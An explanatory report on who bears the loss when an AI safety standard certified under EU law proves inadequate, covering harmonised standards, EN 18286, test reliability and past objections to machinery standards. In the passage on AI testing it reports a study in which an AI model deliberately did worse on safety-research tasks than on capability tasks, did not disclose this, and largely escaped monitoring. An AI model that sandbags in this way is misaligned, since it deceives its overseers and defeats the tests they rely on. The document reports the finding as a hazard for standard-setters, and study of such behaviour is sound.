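# Who bears the risk when a certified AI safety standard turns out to be inadequate

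## What does certification to a safety standard promise, and how can the standard itself be wrong?

A safety standard is a technical document that sets out how to design, test or manage a product so that it is acceptably safe. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and other specialists agree on the text, usually within a national, European or international standards body. Certification is a formal statement, by the maker or an outside examiner, that a product meets the standard. Ladders, pacemakers and insulation boards have such standards, and AI systems are now getting them.

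A certificate covers only whether a product meets the standard. The product's safety also depends on whether the standard is adequate, so a product can satisfy every clause and still cause harm. Someone then has to bear the loss, whether it is a hospital bill, a ruined house or lost wages.

European Union legislation defines the link between standards and safety law, and the EU's 2024 AI Act uses the same arrangement. European terms are therefore a good place to start.

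### From a legal aim to a CE mark

The process begins with EU legislators, whose product laws mostly set only essential requirements, which are broad safety aims without technical detail. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on these laws, explains that the requirements fix the results a product must achieve, or the hazards its maker must deal with, and leave the engineering open. A law on machinery might require that moving parts not injure the operator, without specifying the thickness of the guard. At this stage, the maker must list every risk the product may pose, work out which requirements apply to those risks, and put the analysis on file.

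Standards settle details such as how thick a guard should be. To have one written, the Commission, the EU's executive arm, sends a formal request to one or more of the three European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC for electrical goods and ETSI for telecommunications. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process at CEN and CENELEC. The request names the legal provisions that need support and sets target dates. National delegations then draft the text in a technical committee, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex, called the Z annex, maps the standard's requirements to the legal provisions they serve. Consultants appointed by the Commission check that mapping, the national standards bodies comment and vote, and the result is a harmonised standard.

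At this point the standard has no special legal force. It gains that force when the European Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission checks the standard first, and can refuse to cite it or cite it with restrictions. In a decision on radio equipment, for example, the Commission cited three standards only with restrictions. All three lacked emissions requirements for frequencies below 9 kilohertz, and one allowed performance to be judged by subjective criteria with no stated limits.

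A product that meets a cited harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning it counts as meeting the essential requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the advantage to makers as a reversal of the burden of proof, though the product must still comply with the law. According to Bisconti and Galisai, the maker no longer has to defend its own method line by line, because it can point to a shared method that others have already vetted. EU-OSHA's *European standards* adds that makers also benefit commercially, because member states must let such a product circulate freely.

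The product then goes through conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements. The maker does this alone in the lightest version, but heavier versions require a notified body, a private or public certifier that an EU state has authorised for the task. The version depends on the product law and sometimes also on the choice of standard. The European Commission notes that under the laws on toys, machinery, lifts, radio equipment and several other goods, using cited standards can open a route with no outside examiner, or at least a wider choice of routes. For example, a toy maker can assess a toy itself if the cited standards it uses cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise, it must submit a specimen to a notified body.

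Citing a standard as acceptable may therefore also remove the outside examiner who might have noticed what the standard missed.

Finally the maker signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark records the maker's own claim that the product complies with EU law, and no public authority has to have examined the product. A four-digit number appears beside the mark if a notified body took part. The law professor Deirdre Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the AI Act keeps this model for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. The maker relies on voluntary standards, conformity assessment, a declaration and a CE mark, and no authority evaluates and licenses each system in advance. The first AI standard to complete the process, on quality management, became applicable on 14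 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks such rules.

### Voluntary, up to a point

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A maker may use a national or international standard, or its own specifications, as long as the product is as safe as the law requires. But the maker then loses the presumption of conformity and has to show for itself, in more detail, that the product complies. The European Commission mentions doing this with a deeper risk assessment, or a gap analysis that compares the chosen method with the legal requirements.

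It is hard to quantify how much heavier this is in practice. The EU's Court of Justice touched on the question in a 2024 judgment about public access to standards. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal commentary site, the Court found that cited standards, such as those for toy safety, often become mandatory in practice because alternatives are missing or expensive. It thought other routes could be "difficult, or even impossible" for firms.

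The AI Act provides a second, weaker piece of evidence. When legislators amended it in July 2026, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they attributed a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to the late arrival of standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

Most makers have good reason to adopt the standard, so if it contains a mistake, competing firms will all copy it in good faith, and many people can be injured. More than 3,600 harmonised standards support the single market, according to a Commission proposal on file with the Danish parliament's European affairs committee (Europaudvalget, 2025).

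### Where the presumption stops

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A standard may deal with three of the ten requirements relevant to a product, in which case the maker gets no presumption for the other seven. Under the EU's general law on consumer product safety, the presumption applies only to the relevant risks and risk categories, and only from the date of publication (European Commission, 2026). A maker who follows the international version of a standard instead of the European one gets no presumption, because the two texts can differ and the international one does not show which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

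More important, the maker remains responsible for finding all of its product's risks, even if it follows a standard. The European Commission says the maker has to check whether the standard covers every risk, because it cannot assume that the drafters thought of them all. KAN likewise advises users of standards not to rely solely on the text.

This safeguard is strong on paper but probably weaker in use. A standards body can only declare that a standard aims to cover a requirement, but once the Commission cites the standard, the law presumes that it does. Suppose the Z annex lists a requirement on mechanical hazards as covered, but the clauses leave out one such hazard. The maker can now point to the standard, and the regulator has to show that the standard is wrong. A careful maker would find the gap in its own risk analysis, but one in a hurry has little incentive to look for it.

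### Three failures behind one injury

Imagine that a certified cot injures a baby, and that the standard for cots allows gaps of up to 70 millimetres between the bars.

The product may have departed from the standard, for example because the factory set a cot's bars wrongly and left gaps of 90 millimetres. In that case, the certificate was false for that cot, and the maker broke a rule it claimed to follow.

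The certifier may instead have checked badly. The design drawings showed 90-millimetre gaps, and the notified body approved them without reading the figure. The cot still fails the standard, but the certifier as well as the manufacturer could have prevented it.

The standard may instead have been inadequate, meaning that a product can fully satisfy it and still fail its safety aim. Every gap measures 70 millimetres and the notified body measured them carefully, but a small baby's body fits through a gap that size. The baby is in hospital even though everyone along the chain did their job.

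Liability is harder to assign when a standard is inadequate than when a manufacturer fails to follow it. Much of compensation law begins by looking for someone at fault, and here the obvious candidates can all document that they followed the standard. But the manufacturer also had its own duty to assess risks, so a court could find that it neglected that duty even though it followed the standard.

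### Four ways for a standard to be inadequate

The European Commission describes a harmonised standard as turning a broad aim into technical specifications, methods of measurement and, in some cases, numerical limits. Any of these can be wrong from the start or become outdated. The lawnmower, skin-cancer software, wristband and lock in the examples below are fictional.

A standard can omit a hazard. The standard for robot lawnmowers requires the blades to stop when someone lifts the machine, but no clause covers a child's fingers reaching under the housing while it runs. Committees write about the hazards they know, so standards for new types of product are the most likely to omit one. The radio standards with no limits below 9 kilohertz are a real and fairly mild example, which the Commission caught before it could do much harm.

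A standard's test may not resemble real use. The standard for software that spots skin cancer requires a test on sharp clinic photographs in even light. Patients send blurred phone pictures taken in their bathrooms, and the software misses tumours it would have caught in clinic photographs. AI seems especially prone to this problem. Bisconti and Galisai write that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance, and that benchmarks (standard test sets) often reward surface pattern matching over the ability to generalise.

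A standard's threshold can be too lax. The standard for a fall-detecting wristband allows it to miss one fall in ten. That is a nuisance for a healthy thirty-year-old, but a missed fall can leave a frail person who lives alone on the floor all night. Setting such a limit requires judging how much harm to tolerate, and the right answer differs from one use to another. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set sensible performance thresholds for every sector, since a miss rate that would do for content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the methods and sector-specific standards to set the thresholds. Until the sector-specific standards exist, a product could follow the method faithfully and still perform badly.

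A standard can also become outdated. The standard for electronic door locks prescribes an attack with the tools burglars had when the committee met. Four years later a cheap gadget opens the lock in seconds, but the lock still passes the test. European standards bodies review their standards at least every five years, which is slow for products that change every few months. Bisconti and Galisai argue that evaluating AI once at launch is not enough, because developers update models often and the data around them drifts.

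Revising a standard does not fix the problem immediately either. During a transitional period, the old and new versions usually both give a presumption of conformity. Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old version generally run until they expire, although the European Commission expects makers to follow changes in the state of the art and act on them where necessary. A member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection, which may lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

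Who looks responsible depends on how the standard is inadequate. If it omits a hazard, the maker's own risk analysis should have turned something up. If the prescribed test or limit is inadequate, a maker who ran the test and met the limit has a better excuse. If the standard has become outdated, the argument is about dates and what anyone could have known when the product went on sale.

### Seven places the loss can land

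Whoever suffers a loss bears it unless a rule or contract shifts it to someone else. Seven parties can end up bearing all or part of it.

- The injured person bears the loss when nobody else pays. Lost earnings, care costs and pain stay where they fell. The result is the same if a good claim exists but costs too much to bring.
- The user or owner is often someone other than the injured person: a flat owner whose building needs new cladding, or a hospital that bought a faulty diagnostic system. Bearing the loss here means paying for repair, replacement or lost use, and sometimes compensating the people the product hurt.
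- The maker pays damages, or funds a recall. It may get some of the money back through higher prices, so its customers share the cost.
- A certifier pays compensation because its check should have caught the danger. When the standard is inadequate that is a difficult claim, since the check may have been faultless.
- For a standard writer, bearing the loss means paying compensation for having published a bad document. One faulty standard could bring claims from the users of every product built to it.
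- The state can pay as a defendant, for citing the standard or supervising the certifiers poorly. It can also pay without admitting anything, through public health care, disability benefits or a repair scheme, and then taxpayers carry the loss.
- An insurer pays under a policy that the maker, the owner or the victim bought, and spreads the cost over everyone who pays premiums. It pays only for what the policy covers, and it can often try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible.

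Several of these can happen in turn. For example, a health insurer pays for an operation and recovers the money from the maker, which then claims on its own liability policy. The injured person mostly needs the money soon and may not care whose it is. Who ends up paying matters more for the next product, because that party has a reason to press for a better standard.

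## Which AI safety standards exist, and what might they miss?

An AI developer seeking a certificate in December 2026 has few documents to choose from. The EU has cited one harmonised standard under its AI Act, EN 18286:2026, which covers how a developer manages quality. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work in general. Neither sets a minimum level of accuracy or reliability for a system. The most capable models come under a Code of Practice, which is not a standard.

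### One standard cited, the rest in draft

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed that deadline, and also missed the August 2025 deadline the Commission then set.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that filters job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo's complaint is that the Act demands too much, which a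 delay does not change. The delay gives the committees time to finish their work, but it also leaves people whom a faulty system might injure without most of these protections until at least December 2027.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Commission cited it three months later. The standard supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems (the firms that develop them and put them on the market) to run a quality management system. Draft standards for other articles cover matters closer to the AI system itself. *EN 18286*, a set of slides from the British certifier BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), lists the main ones.

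| Document | What it covers | Status, autumn 2026 | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Cited 14 October 2026 | Yes, for Article 17 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft | No |
| prEN 18284 | Data governance | Draft | No |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Draft | No |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft | No |
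| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Published December 2023 | No |
| Code of Practice | General-purpose models | In use | No |

EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. A developer of job-application software can point to a cited standard for its procedures, but no cited standard covers how accurately the software judges applicants.

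### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code of Practice

ISO/IEC 42001 tells an organisation how to set up, run and improve its management of AI, and certification bodies already sell audits against it. According to the newsletter author adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises the EU AI Act, indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text. The EU therefore left it out of the harmonised standards. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) point out in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the Act, because it concerns the organisation and not any particular system.

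By October 2026 the Commission had not even asked anyone to write a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act would give developers a presumption of conformity if they met a cited standard. The Commission instead points them to the Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament's researchers note that only a harmonised standard can give the presumption.

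The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of this commitment, lists four responsibilities that developers must allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance about it. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. A company could meet all of these sensible requirements and still release a dangerous model if nobody in the four roles knew what to look for.

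### Certifying a process and certifying behaviour

The cot standard in the previous section limited the gap between the bars, and anyone with a ruler could check it. EN 18286 works differently, as its clauses show. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the opening clauses of the October 2025 draft, though the final wording may differ.

The draft defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, so it leaves out customers' expectations, which count in ordinary quality standards. Clause 4.1 requires the provider to establish and continually improve a quality management system that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Under clause 4.2, the provider must work out which legal requirements apply to its AI systems and keep reviewing them. Clause 4.4 requires a written strategy for meeting those requirements, including the ones on accuracy, robustness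 and human oversight.

Clause 4.4.3 of the draft of EN 18286 matters most here because it covers how the provider shows that it has met the requirements. The provider may use cited harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or "other technical specifications or solutions". The draft's example of the last option is a fall detector whose provider may rely on a method it developed internally after an in-depth risk assessment. The fictional wristband standard in the previous section allowed one missed fall in ten, which may have been too lax, but outsiders could at least criticise that number. Under the draft, the specific requirements come from the method the provider chooses.

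An auditor applying such a standard checks whether the company followed a reasonable procedure and kept records. Naderi and colleagues state in their slides that EN 18286 is neither a product conformity assessment procedure nor a risk management system. They also warn that if a provider of AI that is not high-risk uses the standard without clear declarations, the certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement", because the legal duties that give "quality" its meaning do not apply. BSI sells certification, so it had little reason to exaggerate these limits.

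EN 18286 deals more directly with the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. According to BSI, it requires evidence for each AI system, including verification and validation, a technical file, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The draft defines validation as checking against requirements that are adequate for the intended purpose, so a provider that takes the text seriously has to ask whether its own tests are good enough, but the standard does not contain the answer.

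Work by Autischer and colleagues suggests how much an AI system's documentation can leave out. They rebuilt software from an art installation that classifies visitors' facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The documented accuracy was about 54%, which looked tolerable for four categories. Direct testing then showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, close to the 25% expected from a blind guess among four options. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is about 1.39. The model was giving the four emotions nearly equal probability, which the accuracy figure did not show.

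They then improved the model until it passed the catalogue's criteria on reliability and fairness, the two of its six dimensions they examined. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the minimum of 60%, and confidence to 79%, but accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over. The researchers reported this gap. They could not find more training data for that age group, and older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that in other settings the gap would need fixing before certification. The system passed because its average was above the threshold, even though one group of users fell well below it. This was a small self-assessment of an art project, so it can't establish how often the problem occurs elsewhere, but an average could also hide a gap like this in a hospital system.

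### Are the tests good enough to put in a standard?

Critics of early standards could reasonably attribute the missing numbers to immature methods for testing AI, since a committee can only prescribe a good test if somebody has invented one. Bisconti and Galisai point out that standards assume stable methods that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. But many AI models give different outputs when run repeatedly on the same input. Developers can suppress this variation in a laboratory by fixing the settings, but the controlled version often behaves differently from the one in use.

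In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, measured how this variation affects test scores. They wrote questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least one of five leading models had to fail each question at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question, changing names or rearranging the picture while keeping the task and difficulty the same. They kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved the original without tools. After an audit for ambiguity, they had 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

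In one study, 18 models answered every question six times. On the usual measure, accuracy on a single try, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. All five would have passed a standard that required 95%.

Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would give sixteen correct answers if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. With six recorded answers to a question, there are 15 ways to draw four of them. If one of the six was wrong, only 5 of those draws avoid it, so a question with 83% accuracy scores 33% for consistency. The scores for the four questions are then multiplied together. The five best models averaged 85.8%, with the lowest at 80.5%, though all five could solve every family at least some of the time. Across the 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

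If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would give sixteen right answers in a row about 61% of the time. The best models did so far more often, so their mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. A standard that set a threshold for average accuracy would mostly measure tasks the models already do reliably. People who relied on a certified model to read gauges or count pills could see a much higher failure rate than the certificate implied.

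The study has limits as evidence about safety. The researchers picked questions that a model had already got wrong, so the error rates are weak evidence of how models do in ordinary use. Individual human raters got only 90.8% of the retained original questions right, and they weren't asked for sixteen answers in a row. Mistakes like miscounting mugs also don't injure anyone. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the question writers had finished in late July 2026, and they still made these mistakes.

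A longer or harder test might not catch the behaviour reported in OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. The model did worse on the safety tasks and did not disclose it. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model had shown almost no such difference, and the company did not find the exact cause.

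Nearly every product test assumes that the product behaves the same way whatever the test is for. A ladder, for example, holds the same weight whether or not the test is for safety. OpenAI's result undermines this assumption, and it gives standards committees a hazard to consider that they could hardly have known about when CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July. But OpenAI studied research tasks, so its result does not mean that any model has passed a conformity assessment by behaving differently because of the test's purpose.

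### The case for writing standards early

None of this proves that the committees should have waited. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a legal duty to manage risk stays a general principle until someone turns it into specific tasks and checks that an outsider can audit. They suggest that where nobody knows the right threshold, a standard can require a developer to release a system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. It can also require developers to update their stress tests periodically as new kinds of attack and failure appear.

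Autischer and colleagues offer some practical support for using early, imperfect checklists. Fraunhofer finished its catalogue before the AI Act was final, and the catalogue has no legal standing. Even so, working through its questions led the researchers to discover the confidence problem, label their data by age, sex and race, and build a better model. The researchers were willing to rebuild their model, though, which a firm with a launch date might not be.

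Consumer representatives have also backed EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC helped write the standard from the beginning, so its approval is not independent, but its involvement shows that industry did not write the standard alone.

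The best argument for process standards is that they age better than test thresholds. A threshold from 2023 would look odd today, but an instruction to monitor a system after sale and report serious incidents will still make sense when the current models are gone. A process standard can also cover new discoveries without being reworded. After OpenAI published its finding, a provider that followed EN 18286 properly should have asked whether its own systems might behave the same way, because it has to keep its risk controls and monitoring up to date.

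A clause that tells the provider to choose a suitable method goes out of date slowly, partly because it leaves the hard decision to the provider. Two competitors can therefore be certified to the same standard and tolerate very different failure rates. This helps an injured person who claims compensation, because a provider that set its own threshold cannot easily blame the committee that wrote the standard. But it also makes the claim harder to prove, because the evidence that the threshold was too lax will be in the provider's own files.

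Process standards therefore depend on the drafts on accuracy, robustness and risk being finished and then updated quickly. Standard-setting has been slow so far. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to citation, while the 16 newest models in the study by Kelly and colleagues appeared within about four months. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

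### Who can see the drafting

Revision also depends on someone noticing what a draft leaves out, and outsiders see little of the drafting. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman's summary of the complaint, the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on their joint AI committee or whose interests they represent. The minutes were not public either, and the group said that big technology companies prevailed in the work.

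In its reply, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers and advisers but do not draft the text. The Commission said it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the text follows proper procedure and matches the law. For AI, it has also decided to assess the standards with its own staff, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts together in February 2025. When asked earlier for the experts' affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

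European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made public her request for more openness from the bodies that write these standards. The request came with suggestions rather than an order.

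The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. It has not decided whether the same applies to the standards committees' agendas, minutes and lists of participants, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026). Someone hurt by a certified AI system can therefore read the clause that allowed the hazard, but may be unable to find out whether the committee discussed the hazard or who argued for leaving it out.

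## What happens in Europe when an approved standard is found to be unsafe?

Under EU law, only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a harmonised standard. Anyone else has to persuade one of them to object, even a person hurt by a certified product who can show which clause allowed the hazard.

### How an objection works

Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, sets out the procedure for formal objections to harmonised standards. The objector must send the Commission a detailed explanation of why they believe the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults the committee of national officials for the product law in question, or other experts if there is no such committee.

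If the Commission has not yet cited the standard, it can cite it, cite it with restrictions or refuse to cite it. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission tells the standards body its decision and can ask for a revision, but the standards body's committee still writes the new text.

The Commission can act more freely before a standard is cited than afterwards. For an uncited standard, it follows the advisory procedure, in which it must listen to national officials but may overrule them. To change an existing citation, it must use the examination procedure, in which a large enough majority of member states can block its decision. Article 11 sets no deadline for that decision and does not provide for suspending the citation in the meantime, so makers keep the presumption of conformity until the Commission decides, however serious the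 objection.

Injured people cannot object, and neither can consumer groups, trade unions, insurers or notified bodies, although some of them will know more about the accidents than any ministry. The courts are a poor substitute because, although EU judges can annul a citation as a legal act, private parties can challenge such general measures only under narrow conditions.

There is a reasonable case for limiting who can challenge a standard. Hundreds of firms may have designed products around it, and a competitor with a different design would have good reason to attack it. Governments can use their inspectors and accident records to filter out weak complaints. But they also have other priorities, so they may not take up a well-founded complaint.

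### Wood chippers: July 2012 to April 2020

France took up a complaint about wood chippers that were killing people. A worker feeds branches by hand into a horizontal chute, where rollers at the back grip them and blades behind the rollers cut them up. The rollers can grip a sleeve or glove just as easily. A safety bar around the mouth of the chute is supposed to stop the rollers when someone pushes against it.

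The French Ministry of Agriculture's *Directive on the safety of in-service wood chippers* (2016), issued jointly with the labour ministry, describes the accidents. Some victims had climbed into the chute to clear it, or had pushed plant litter towards the rollers with a hand or foot. Others were dragged in when a branch snagged their clothing or, in some cases, the rope of the harness they were wearing. None of the victims stopped the machine with its protective devices, either because they could not operate them or because the devices failed.

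The standard for these machines was EN 13525. France argued that two of its clauses, on stopping the rollers and on the hazards of the rollers and blades, did not properly allow for an operator who was already being pulled in and could not reach the stop control.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 November 2007 | The Commission first cites an earlier version of EN 13525 |
| 25 December 2009 | The 2009 version takes effect |
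| July 2012 | France lodges its formal objection |
| 17 December 2014 | The Commission decides to withdraw the citation |
| 13 March 2015 | The Commission publishes a new list of cited standards without EN 13525 |
| 31 August 2016 | The French ministries set deadlines for chippers already in use |
| About September 2017 | Employers must have made the most dangerous chippers safe |
| About March 2018 | Employers must have made the others safe |
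| April 2020 | CEN publishes a new EN 13525 |

France objected under the machinery law, which had its own version of the procedure. It did so because of the accidents and because it had found it difficult to get the standard's text changed. The Commission took 29 months to agree. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 17 December 2014* (2014) explains that machines designed to the standard presented major risks to operators and bystanders, "fatal accidents having been already encountered". Throughout those 29 months, new chippers built to the standard were still presumed to conform to the law.

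The standard may not have been at fault in every accident. The French ministries also listed chippers with no emergency stop, and safety bars that a worker could disable with an everyday tool. Some of those machines may have violated the standard as well as the law. The Commission's finding was narrower and more damaging to the standard, because it concerned machines designed to comply with it.

### Employers had deadlines and makers had an invitation

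Withdrawing the citation did not recall any machines. The French ministries explained that the standard still existed and only its legal significance had changed. Manufacturers could no longer rely on it alone when selling new chippers. The several thousand already in use in France did not automatically become unlawful, and someone had to examine each one against the rules that applied when it first went on sale.

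Employers got that job 20 months after the Commission's decision. They had 12 months to deal with the most dangerous machines, including chippers with a chute so low or shallow that a hand or foot could reach the rollers, and those with a safety bar that a trapped worker would not press by accident. As a guide, the ministries wanted the chute floor at least 600 millimetres above the ground and the chute at least 1,500 millimetres deep. Employers had 18 months to fix other faults. Until they fixed a machine, they had to take precautions or stop using it. Heads of agricultural colleges had similar duties, and the ministries asked them to keep students off any chipper that a risk assessment had shown to be unsafe.

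The ministries "invited" makers to assess the chippers they had sold and to offer users a fix. Importers, dealers and rental firms had to make sure that the machines they supplied complied. The directive bound employers, but makers could decline the invitation without breaching it. Makers still had their original duty under the machinery law. But a maker who had followed the cited standard could rely on the presumption of conformity, and an employer would have had to rebut it to make the maker pay for the repair.

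French law also let an employer undo the purchase of a non-compliant machine bought less than a year earlier, which could pass the cost back to the seller. But by the time the directive came out, that year had run out for everyone who bought a chipper while EN 13525 was still cited, because the standard had left the list of cited standards more than 17 months earlier.

Employers also still had to test safety bars against the old standard. They had to check regularly that the bar would trip at no more than 150 newtons on its horizontal parts, roughly the effort of lifting 15 kilograms, and 200 newtons on its vertical parts. Those limits came from the clause on stopping the rollers, one of the two clauses France had objected to. The limits were not necessarily wrong, since France's complaint may have concerned other parts of the clause, but the ministries had nothing better to use until a new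 standard appeared.

The 2016 estimate for revising the forestry machinery standard was up to two years, but the work took more than three and a half. CEN rewrote the chapters on operator controls and mechanical hazards, and the 2020 edition includes tests of whether the safety bars work. Britain's committee still voted against it. According to the national foreword in BSI's *Forestry machinery* (2020), the committee was concerned that the standard "does not seek to improve safety", though most of its detailed objections were about noise tests and unclear drawings. BSI had to publish the standard because it is a member of CEN.

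The new edition does not apply to chippers made before its publication, according to *Forestry machinery* (2020), an entry in the catalogue of DPS, the Albanian standards body. The safety of a worker using an older machine depended on any changes the employer had made to it.

### A mower built to the outgoing standard

A government can also act against a single product without challenging the standard. Under the safeguard clause in the machinery law, a state that finds a CE-marked machine dangerous must take it off the market and inform the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. Latvia used this clause against an electric lawnmower made by GGP Italy (*GGP Italy v Commission*, EU General Court, 2017).

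In 2013 the Latvian consumer authority obtained some of the mowers from a distributor, and a Slovenian test institute measured one. The tip of the blade passed 87 millimetres from the rear wall of its housing, but the 2010 version of the mower standard required at least 120 millimetres. The 2006 version had required no precise distance, and GGP Italy had declared the mower compliant with that version in September 2012, after a notified body examined it.

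Latvia announced a sales ban, and the distributor withdrew the mower. A European safety alert warned of cuts to the feet or hands, though it did not class the risk as serious. In June 2015 the Commission declared Latvia's measure justified, and Sweden then announced a ban on the mower's sale and use. GGP Italy sued, mainly to protect its reputation, since it had stopped making the model in 2013.

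The Commission argued that the 2006 standard had already lost its force on 29 December 2009, when a new directive replaced the 1998 machinery directive under which the Commission had cited it. On this view, mower makers had no harmonised standard for about 15 months, until the Commission cited the 2010 version on 8 April 2011, and after that only the 2010 version counted.

The General Court disagreed. Citation gives a standard its legal force, so ending that force takes another published act, and firms must be able to foresee when the rules will change. The Commission had never published an end date for the 2006 version. Under a note in its own table of standards, the presumption of conformity generally ends on the standards body's withdrawal date, which CENELEC had set as 1 September 2013. Both versions therefore gave that presumption up to and including 31 August 2013. The Court added that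 the Commission's reading would have left manufacturers with about 200 fewer usable standards when the new directive took effect.

On 26 January 2017 the Court annulled the Commission's decision and ordered it to pay GGP Italy's costs.

The Court said that Latvia and the Commission could still have used the safeguard clause against a mower that met the old standard, but that they had to prove the mower itself broke the essential requirements. The law requires guards to be at an adequate distance from the danger. The Commission relied only on the comparison with the newer version of the standard, so it never showed that 87 millimetres was inadequate, though the Court did not find that the mower was safe.

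The Court's reasoning is hard to fault on the law. Manufacturers need time to redesign and retool, and a firm that follows a published rule should not learn later that it had expired without notice. But for almost 29 months, mowers built to either version could be sold with the same CE mark. The expert committee had already decided that the gap should be at least 120 millimetres, so users bore any extra risk from a gap of 87 millimetres. That risk may have been small, as the judgment mentions no injuries.

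### Germany tries to fill the gaps itself

Germany's more direct remedy was to add its own requirements. It demanded national approvals and a German conformity mark for certain construction products, even if they already had the CE mark. The products were doors, gates and thermal insulation, according to EPLF, a trade association of laminate flooring makers. The Commission challenged the requirements before the Court of Justice of the EU in *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (C-100/13, 2014). The Court held that they unlawfully restricted the products' access to the German market, according to *Current status of the approval concept revision*, an article in the concrete industry journal BFT International.

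So in 2015 Germany formally objected to six construction standards under the construction products law. In January 2017 the Commission rejected two of the objections, on wood flooring and on surfaces for sports areas. The German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Construction products* (2017) explains the government's concern that, without additional national rules, a builder laying a floor in a nursery or gymnasium could no longer check whether the material gave off harmful substances, and the maker would not have to document it. The Commission considered such additional requirements in the standards unlawful and had removed references to national rules from them.

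Germany sued in case T-229/17, and the General Court dismissed the case on 10 April 2019. *ECG confirms European harmonisation of standards* (2019), from the wood industry news service EUWID, reports that the Court found additional national requirements inadmissible for products under harmonised standards. According to minutes of a construction products group published by the European Commission (2019), Commission officials interpreted the judgment to mean that the harmonised system is exhaustive, so member states may not add to it on their own.

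Because standards for construction products are exhaustive, they can prevent national authorities from filling a gap with a test of their own. Germany could neither add the missing check nor make the Commission add it. A machine maker, by contrast, must still deal with a hazard that the standard omits.

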